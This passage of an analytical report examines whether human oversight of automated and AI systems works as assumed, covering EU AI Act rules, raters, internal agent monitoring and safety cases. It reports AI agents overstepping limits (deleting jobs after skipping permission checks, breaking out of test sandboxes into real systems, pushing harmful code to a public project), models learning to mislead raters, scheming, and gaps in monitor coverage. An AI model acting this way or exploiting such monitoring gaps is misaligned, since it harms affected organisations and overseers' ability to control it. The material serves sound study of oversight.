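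One reply is that lawmakers do not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, alongside rules on risk management, data quality and accuracy, and it particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the others. A person who catches only a third of the remaining errors is still useful if nobody has relaxed the other protections. But Rasmussen's work on layered defences suggests that people do relax them. A provider who expects a doctor to check every output has less reason to spend money to remove the last errors.

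Another reply is that overseers fail because of their working conditions, which organisations can change. The EDPS recommends training, better interfaces, audits, sampling and enough time for review. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides some evidence for this view, since participants refused more of an agent's bad requests when the prompt explained the consequences. The reply works best for rules that require good conditions, but Article 14 leaves most of those conditions to the judgement of providers and deployers.

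People may also want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy. An official can listen to an applicant whose circumstances changed last week, give reasons and take responsibility for the decision. These reasons strongly support human review after a complaint, because the complaint gives the reviewer new information and a reason to doubt the computer. They lend less support to the routine approval of hundreds of cases in which the reviewer sees only the information the computer used.

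Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This proposal does not simply remove the human, and someone who defends oversight because it works under good conditions could accept most of it. The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to prove that oversight works, and when.

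The first step of Green's argument has more support than the second. Low catch rates, like the 13.6 per cent among Anthropic's testers, show that a human check can be weak. Showing that the promise of a check legitimises bad systems would require knowing what governments would have done without that promise. Some might have abandoned the algorithm, but others might have used it with no human check.

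### Promises compared with practice

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to classify unemployed people, which determined what kind of help they could get. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that advisers had the authority to override the result but often could not intervene effectively because of heavy workloads, insufficient training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. A rule like clause (d) of Article 14 would have changed little, because the advisers already had the formal power it describes.

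Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, New York Times, 2024) reports that officers are trained to overrule the software when the evidence justifies it. According to officials, officers accept its score about 95 per cent of the time.

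That figure alone does not prove that officers rubber-stamp the scores. As with the approval rate for permission prompts, one would need to know how many of the scores were wrong and whether those were the ones the officers changed. The officers also answer the questionnaire, so an officer who fears for a woman's safety may choose the higher-scoring answer when in doubt. No override would then appear in the records, even though the officer's judgement had affected the result.

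Outcomes do not settle the matter either. If the software rates a woman as at high risk, the police protect her and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. A low override rate can also hide disagreement if reviewers have to give more justification for disagreeing with the system than for agreeing, which DLA Piper warns may happen.

Time per decision can reveal more, because it limits what a reviewer could have read. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the journalists Patrick Rucker (The Capitol Forum), Maya Miller and David Armstrong (both ProPublica) described how the US health insurer Cigna handled some claims. Software flagged those in which the treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Internal documents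 showed that the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Regulators told the journalists that they expect an insurer's doctors to examine patients' records before refusing a claim on medical grounds.

Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment and denies nobody care, because it reviews claims after patients have been treated. The 1.2-second average does not show that the refusals were wrong, since a simple claim may only require comparing two codes. But in that case the software could have refused the claims by itself. Nobody can examine a medical record that quickly, so the average is good evidence that doctors did not review claims as regulators imagined, however many of the refusals were correct.

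In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver whose only job was to watch. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

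The investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Anyone who watched a sample could have learned how often drivers looked away from the road, which no written procedure would show.

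Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this kind of outcome, the "moral crumple zone". A human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. The case is not a pure example, because the driver was at fault. It still supports Green's point about accountability, since Uber had designed the job but only the driver was convicted.

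### Physicians and a failing classifier

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports a randomised trial of overseers who, unlike the one in the Tempe crash, were looking. The consultant Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers reduced the system's reliability in steps, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. In the last block of cases, they deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

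The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. Only 6 of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5 per cent) said so.

Judging by their accuracy, the physicians appear to have overruled the system too often when it was good and too seldom when it was useless, rather than obeying it blindly. At the start, someone who accepted every answer from a system that was right 90 per cent of the time would have beaten the physicians by about nine points. If a reliability of 0 means that every one of the system's answers was wrong, the physicians must have rejected at least 58 per cent of them to score 58 per cent.

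If so, encouraging the physicians to override more often would not have solved the problem, because it would have reduced accuracy in the early cases. The physicians lacked a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Many also rejected individual answers without concluding that something was wrong with the system. This matters for clause (a) of Article 14, which says overseers should be able to detect anomalies and malfunctions. If a physician corrects one patient's diagnosis but does not report a fault, the system stays in use for the next patient.

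Some of the physicians had to form their own judgement before they saw the system's answer. Designers often recommend this technique, called cognitive forcing, as a remedy for automation bias, because it lets people judge a case before the system's answer can influence them. It did not improve the physicians' performance. In the last block, this group scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the answer first.

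The difference is too uncertain to show that judging first does harm. If the two groups were equal in size, each had only 24 people, and Neely gives no margin of error. But the result counts against assuming that an independent judgment is enough. Such a judgment helps only if the reviewer is skilled enough to judge correctly and then keeps to that answer when the computer disagrees. Physicians who found the sounds difficult may have had little confidence in their first answer.

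The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Most real systems do not fail so abruptly. A gradual decline would probably be harder to notice, though physicians on a ward have information that the participants did not, such as how a patient responds to treatment. Neely reports that the researchers call their results initial evidence. They favour organisation-level controls, which can reveal patterns across thousands of decisions that no single physician would see.

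### What an inspector can learn from documents

A regulator or customer who wants to know whether a person really decides will usually start with paperwork. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for effective oversight by clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Documents contain some evidence about each condition, and about independence and automation bias, but the limits of that evidence differ in each case.

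| Part of the guarantee | What documents can establish | What requires watching or testing people |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers may override, and the software lets them | Whether those who do so face criticism or extra work |
| Time | The maximum average time per decision | What reviewers do with that time |
| Knowledge | Training and instructions exist | Whether reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones |
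| Awareness of automation bias | Reviewers have received a warning | Whether they still accept wrong outputs |
| Independence | The order in which the screen shows information | Whether a second reviewer has already heard the first one's answer |
| Ability to stop the system | A stop control exists and works | Whether the overseer recognises when to use it, and acts in time |

An inspector can more easily use documents to disprove a guarantee than to confirm it. Suppose a company receives 5,000 job applications a week and employs two reviewers for 35 hours each. Even if they never take a break, they have about 50 seconds per application. If the company claims that they read every CV and covering letter in full, an inspector can reject the claim from these figures alone. With 40 reviewers, the claim would be possible, but the inspector still wouldn't know whether it was true.

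The AI Act will produce more paperwork of this kind. Under Article 27, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and the assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight. This duty applies from 2 December 2027, and deployers will have to notify the authorities of the results, according to the European Commission's November 2026 notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A description written before deployment can only describe work-as-imagined. Deployers must update it if they consider that something has changed, but a manager who does not know that reviewers have started to skim will not know that it needs updating.

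Logs of decisions are more informative than a policy because they record what happened. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is meant for EU institutions, but DLA Piper also recommends it to companies, partly because it covers measures such as override frequency, reaction times and error-detection rates. Override frequency and reaction times can be taken directly from a log, but they have the same ambiguities as the VioGén figure. A log may also record a case as open for four minutes when the reviewer was away from the screen.

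An error-detection rate is closer to what the guarantee is about, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. An organisation can have experts re-examine a sample of past decisions, or place known errors in the reviewers' normal work, as Neely recommends. Neither Article 14 nor the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement require it to do so. An organisation could therefore have the right policy, trained reviewers and complete logs without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

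## Do the people who rate and monitor AI models work as their developers assume?

AI companies also depend on oversight by raters and by the staff who monitor the companies' own agents. Few laws govern how either group works, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies, journalists and a few invited reviewers.

### How a rating becomes training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores mean a predicted even split, and a one-point lead means that 73 per cent of raters are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally,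 the developer trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. Nobody has seen most of the answers scored at this stage, so a habit that raters share can affect far more text than they read.

Developers assume that raters read each answer to the end, follow the guidelines, judge for themselves and know enough about the subject. Developers now also train models on automatic tests and on ratings from other models, which reduces their reliance on these assumptions but does not eliminate it.

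Departures from what developers assume do more damage when raters make the same mistake. Suppose that careful raters prefer a correct answer to a polished but wrong one 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. If 40 per cent of the raters click at random instead, the correct answer still wins 74 per cent of comparisons and leads by about one point. The training signal is weaker but still favours the correct answer, and collecting more ratings helps.

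If 40 per cent of raters skim and choose the polished answer over the correct one nine times out of ten, while the rest choose the correct one just as often, the correct answer wins only 58 per cent of comparisons. If 60 per cent skim, it wins 42 per cent and gets the lower score. More ratings would then only reinforce the reward model's wrong ranking.

### Disagreement, time and expertise

Raters often disagree. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73 per cent of comparisons. Many comparisons have no single right answer, since one careful rater may prefer a short reply and another a thorough one. If every comparison did have one, and each contractor judged independently, this rate of agreement would mean that each was right about 84 per cent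 of the time. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor, and a single label does not show whether the choice came from a difference in taste or a careless click.

Some raters have had to judge subjects they did not understand. TechCrunch reported in *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (2024) that contractors could once skip a prompt if they didn't know enough about, say, coding or mathematics. New guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood instead of skipping the prompt, and to add a note, which helps only if somebody reads it before using the rating.

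Some raters also have little time for each task. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Guardian, 2025) describes raters employed through a contractor, with pay starting at $16 an hour. One said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although each response was around 500 words long. If a task included two such responses, reading them would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, leaving 11 to check every factual claim. Google replied that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements of a model's quality more than the model itself. The workers quoted chose to speak to a journalist, and conditions elsewhere may be better.

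Raters' work can get harder as a model learns to please them, even if their guidelines and time limit stay the same. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers from a model before and after it was trained with rewards for apparent quality. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

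### Raters who ask a model

A rater can also hand the task to a language model. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on a crowdsourcing site had used one to summarise medical abstracts. The estimate came from a few dozen people doing one writing task, soon after such tools became popular. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34 per cent of participants on another online platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

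Neither figure is an estimate for raters who work for AI companies. A rater who chooses between two answers with one click saves less typing by using a model than someone doing a writing task, but can save a lot of reading. Employers may also watch their raters more closely than a survey platform does. But models are much better than they were in 2023, and a worker under a time limit has more reason to use one.

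If raters consult a model, the developer gets the model's preferences instead of the human judgement it paid for. A model that favours long or confident answers will bias every rater who relies on it, and collecting more ratings won't remove that bias. The ratings may even look better, because raters who ask the same model will agree more often. A developer that measures quality by agreement would then reward raters who had stopped judging for themselves.

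### What Anthropic had not considered about its feedback workers

Companies can also be wrong about what their raters can do with a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of the dangers its models pose, disclosed one such failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 feedback workers had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these exchanges. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, often without a process that could have stopped someone dangerous.

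The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of anything they would have flagged. Anybody who checked that record would have found no flags from the feedback platforms, whether or not anyone had misused them. In its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model search the stored transcripts. Staff then read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from people paid to provoke bad behaviour, along with 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but Anthropic now considered it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about.

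### What monitoring staff get to see

The same risk report argues that misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

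This review compared documents and did not check them against how people work. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also drawn on written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees.

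Outsiders could see a fair amount about how the monitoring was set up. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, reports that automatic monitors checked 25 per cent of consequential actions by common coding agents after the event. They also checked 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, and 0.02 per cent of most of the rest. A separate monitor, limited to the model's output, covered a larger share of some kinds of traffic. A second stage of software removed false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to people.

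With 50 cases a week, one person working 35 hours could spend 42 minutes on each, so the staff who read them may well do it carefully. But they can judge only the cases that reach them. If a monitor samples 0.2 per cent of requests at random, and ten requests in a session would reveal a problem, the chance that it reads at least one of the ten is about 2 per cent. With 1,000 revealing requests the chance rises to 86 per cent, but by then the agent has been causing trouble for a long time.

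The public version also acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all use of agents and could be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the full account likely to look worse than the public one, at Anthropic or any company that does the same.

An incident in the risk report shows how AI use can go unmonitored without anyone intending it. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs, which people noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's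 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made by the end of August, including extending monitoring to most internal use of agents and working on controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Over three weeks, OpenAI let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine its code and internal documents and interview about a dozen staff, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). The reviewers estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

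Reading the code can reveal a gap in coverage that no policy mentions, and engineers can explain why it exists. But the exercise focused on how much traffic OpenAI monitored and whether agents could get around the monitoring, rather than on how often staff recognise a bad case when they read one, which interviews would be a poor way to measure. METR also studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that AI companies do not make standardised claims about safety that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. For example, a company that says "We monitor our agents" could be checking almost any share of their activity.

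### Tests that were not cut off from the internet

Monitoring staff also need to know where a model is really working. Hollnagel calls the conditions that planners take for granted the "World-as-Imagined". In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran on its models in 2026, those assumptions were wrong. Each model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

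Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Neither company knew that the connection was open. The first three incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them when it published this account, and neither had noticed anything.

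Anthropic found the incidents only by reviewing past test records. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three of them. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The false belief about the connection had therefore lasted through about six months of testing.

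Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time and reading transcripts more thoroughly would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. That seems right, but a reader who believed the instructions might have mistaken an attack on a real company for a successful exercise. Anthropic also suggests checking every route to the internet before testing, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

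In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. But in September, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Both explanations can be true, because a closed connection would have prevented the harm whatever the models believed.

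The revision matters for monitoring because many monitors read a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on records of the incidents, it found they would have missed the incident it considered most concerning. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so the monitor's check was in effect primed. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in the same tests, but the company already knew what it was looking for.

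### The maintainer who refused

People outside the test did better in another incident that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with several models, of which 10 involved unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten came from its Mythos 5 model, which took part in 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer recognised the problem and refused the change.

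This is good evidence that human review can stop a capable agent even when the agent is trying to get its way. Unlike people answering permission prompts, maintainers expect to examine code from strangers and can leave a proposal waiting without holding up their own work. But this is one refusal, and we cannot infer from it how many maintainers would have accepted the same change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but considered the margin narrow in several cases because it relied on human vigilance rather than a dependable technical barrier.

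AISI's own monitoring was slower. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not detect them until 28 July, after which staff stopped every run within an hour. The exercise had no monitor of its own to watch it as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not expected agents to use the connection to target real people, so its planned safeguards did not include the maintainer who stopped the worst attempt. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen, and it no longer allows internet access by default.

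## What does the gap do to a safety case?

AISI was slow to revisit its judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk. A safety case should make such a judgement easier to revisit, because the people writing it must record what they assume and why. British nuclear sites must have one for any operation that may affect safety. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, says a safety case should set out a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

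A claim is a statement that the authors want readers to accept, such as "This coding agent will not cause a loss of more than £1 million in the next year". An argument explains why several smaller claims together support a larger one. Evidence, such as test results or operating records, supports the smallest claims directly. In this example, the smaller claims might be:

- The agent seldom attempts a dangerous action.
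- A classifier blocks most of the dangerous actions that the agent does attempt.
- A human reviewer stops most of those that the classifier misses.

Whoever writes the safety case must also show that the reviewer does not tend to miss the same actions as the classifier. This is a side-claim, a condition that must hold for a step in the argument to work.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. Some contradict a claim. For example, logs may show that the reviewer approves most actions within two seconds. Others weaken the evidence for a claim without contradicting it. For example, a catch rate of 90 per cent may come from reviewers who saw only 20 items and knew that some were bad. Those making the case can respond with better evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the system. If doubt remains, someone has to estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

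Safety cases for AI mostly use three kinds of argument: that the model could not cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), and that the model would not try (alignment). Control arguments explicitly depend on whoever reviews the model's actions. Inability arguments can also depend on oversight, when the claim is that the model is not capable enough to get past it, but this dependence is easier to overlook.

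The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists similar faults in nuclear safety cases. One is claiming, with "little or no substantiation", that operators will take the right action in time. Another is an unsupported assumption made early in the case and later presented as fact.

### Google DeepMind's premise about employees

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when outsiders examined the argument.

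The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case and noted their doubts separately, to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then worked through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and afterwards criticising the other's work. The team tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural bias towards finding it safe.

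DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, that the company will oversee AI agents at least as closely as employees, and that AI agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight. If so, a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have it. If ordinary oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a much less stealthy model could cause severe harm, and failing those tests would be little evidence that a model is safe.

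DeepMind described its evidence for the claim about employees as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers called this "an intuitive analogy" and concluded that DeepMind had established none of the three parts.

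They also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In each case a single bad change got through the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

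CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set the threshold themselves at $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage, though a saboteur could presumably have submitted the same faulty update. A few disasters are enough to refute a claim that employees "cannot" cause severe harm, but they do not show how often oversight fails. A safety case needs some idea of that rate, and the analogy does not provide one either.

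### The counter-case on oversight

The reviewers developed their doubts into a counter-case, a structured argument that the original conclusion does not follow. They first pointed out that DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene or how to shut the system down. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In their recommendations to developers, the reviewers say that nobody can meaningfully review a claim that "default oversight exists" without knowing what that oversight consists of.

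AI systems also differ from employees in ways that weaken the comparison. An AI system can work faster than a person and produce more than anyone can read. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so they can all fail in the same way, which a thousand employees are unlikely to do. A model may also be so good at one skill, such as finding security holes, that its reviewers cannot follow what it has done.

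The reviewers expected oversight of AI to be weaker in practice than oversight of employees. Companies save money by checking less, and staff trust a system more as it builds a good record. People are also subject to automation bias, tiredness, time pressure and manipulation. As evidence of manipulation, the reviewers could use DeepMind's own results, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected.

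The reviewers added that oversight may change. If AI systems help to write the monitoring software, tests and logs, the safeguards partly depend on the systems they are meant to check.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers report no reply to their criticisms. DeepMind had already listed several of the same weaknesses as defeaters in its own paper. It acknowledged that an AI system might act too fast for human overseers, that large volumes of AI-generated code might get weaker review, and that economic pressure might lead a developer to relax oversight. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

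This is a strong criticism of the argument, but it is not evidence that oversight at DeepMind was poor. The reviewers compared documents, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report, and did not watch anyone work. DeepMind may have had better evidence that it did not publish. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They praised the paper for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field.

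### Replacing the assumption with a detection rate

A company that buys an AI model does not also get its developer's code reviewers and security staff. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explores this problem through a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the roles of safety expert and decision-maker. They first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case.

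Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's inability argument did not transfer well, partly because its conclusion depended on conditions inside Google. They therefore suggest that it was really a control argument. They also expect genuine inability arguments to become unworkable for the most capable models. Developers would then have to rely more on safeguards, including human review.

RobotCorp's safety case initially inherited the assumption that oversight works as well on an AI system as on employees. The team withdrew this assumption because it contained no quantity and no measurement could count against it, so it did not help the case.

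The new claim is that RobotCorp will catch at least a proportion *E* of harmful changes before they enter the product's code. Testers are to measure *E* by planting harmful changes, and the checks must not raise more false alarms than the developers can handle. The test assumes an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the full review process and can spread an attack over any number of pull requests. The opponent cannot alter the checking tools or the records that trace each change to an approved requirement.

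RobotCorp would use both automated tools and human reviewers to reach *E*. Several tools with different blind spots would check every change, and another would examine the agent's changes together to find attacks that no single change reveals. Two people would review any change that affects safety. Neither would see the agent's explanation at first, and the engineer who prompted the agent could not be a reviewer. This would make the review closer to an independent check than a primed one. The team also proposed a trial to test whether withholding the explanation helps. It would compare reviewers who see the explanation with reviewers who do not, and record whether either group catches fewer faults as the work goes on.

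The required value of *E* depends on the rest of the case. RobotCorp wants the probability of unacceptable harm from a scheming agent to stay below 1 in 40,000 over three months. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent submits a harmful change in that period, and that physical safeguards on the robots prevent harm from 90 per cent of the changes that get past the reviewers. The probability of harm is then 0.01 × (1 − *E*) × 0.1, so *E* has to be above 97.5 per cent. This assumes that a change that gets past the reviewers is no more likely than others to get past the physical safeguards. The 1 in 100 and 90 per cent figures are invented, and the paper does not set a value for *E*, but the calculation shows how effective oversight may need to be.

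Barrett and colleagues list ten defeaters to the oversight argument and consider four of them cancelled, because the new claim no longer assumes that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent. One of the four is that the agent's descriptions of its changes may sway reviewers. But elsewhere in the same safety case, they list as a defeater that these descriptions can steer reviewers' attention even when the agent's fuller explanation is withheld. Another of the four is that the agent writes more code than people can read, which could still weaken the two-person review. These doubts still seem relevant. They no longer undermine an unstated assumption about people, but they are reasons why the measured value of *E* might turn out to be too low.

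That is still an improvement, because a company that measures *E* can find out that it was wrong. But RobotCorp is fictional, and the case lists the evidence for each part of the code review as still to be gathered. The team also changed the decision the case was meant to support. RobotCorp's head of product development now has to decide whether to pay for further work on the safeguards, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

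### When one layer is weaker than assumed

A gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done can break a safety argument in at least four ways:

- The authors assume a catch rate that reviewers do not achieve in ordinary conditions.
- The authors treat two layers of protection as independent, but both tend to miss the same things.
- The catch rate was right when somebody approved the case, but has since fallen.
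- The authors offer evidence that a procedure exists as evidence that it works.

Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, in which paid testers and a classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, lets us put numbers on the first two. If an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, the classifier would miss about 11 at the rate measured in the experiment. Someone writing a safety case might assume that a human reviewer catches 90 per cent of those, so that only 1.1 get through.

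The testers did much worse than that, refusing 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2 per cent. At that rate, about 10.4 of the 100 dangerous actions get past both the classifier and the reviewer. This is more than nine times the safety case's prediction, and close to the 11 that would get through without a reviewer.

| What the safety case uses for the reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions that get past both, per 100 |
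|---|---|---|
| An assumed catch rate | 90% | 1.1 |
| The testers' rate on all dangerous commands | 13.6% | 9.5 |
| The testers' rate on commands that the classifier missed | 5.2% | 10.4 |

The middle row shows what a more careful author might calculate. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands, so 86.4 per cent of the classifier's 11 misses, or 9.5, should get through. This is correct only if the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, and they were not. The testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2 per cent of the 116 that it missed. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, and a shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

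If the two layers' miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of dangerous actions that gets past both is *m*₁*m*₂ + *c*, where *c* is the covariance of their misses. It is positive if the actions that one layer misses are also harder for the other to catch. In the experiment, *m*₁*m*₂ is 0.095 and *c* is about 0.009. The overlap makes only a small difference here, mainly because the testers caught so few dangerous actions that it could not much reduce what they added.

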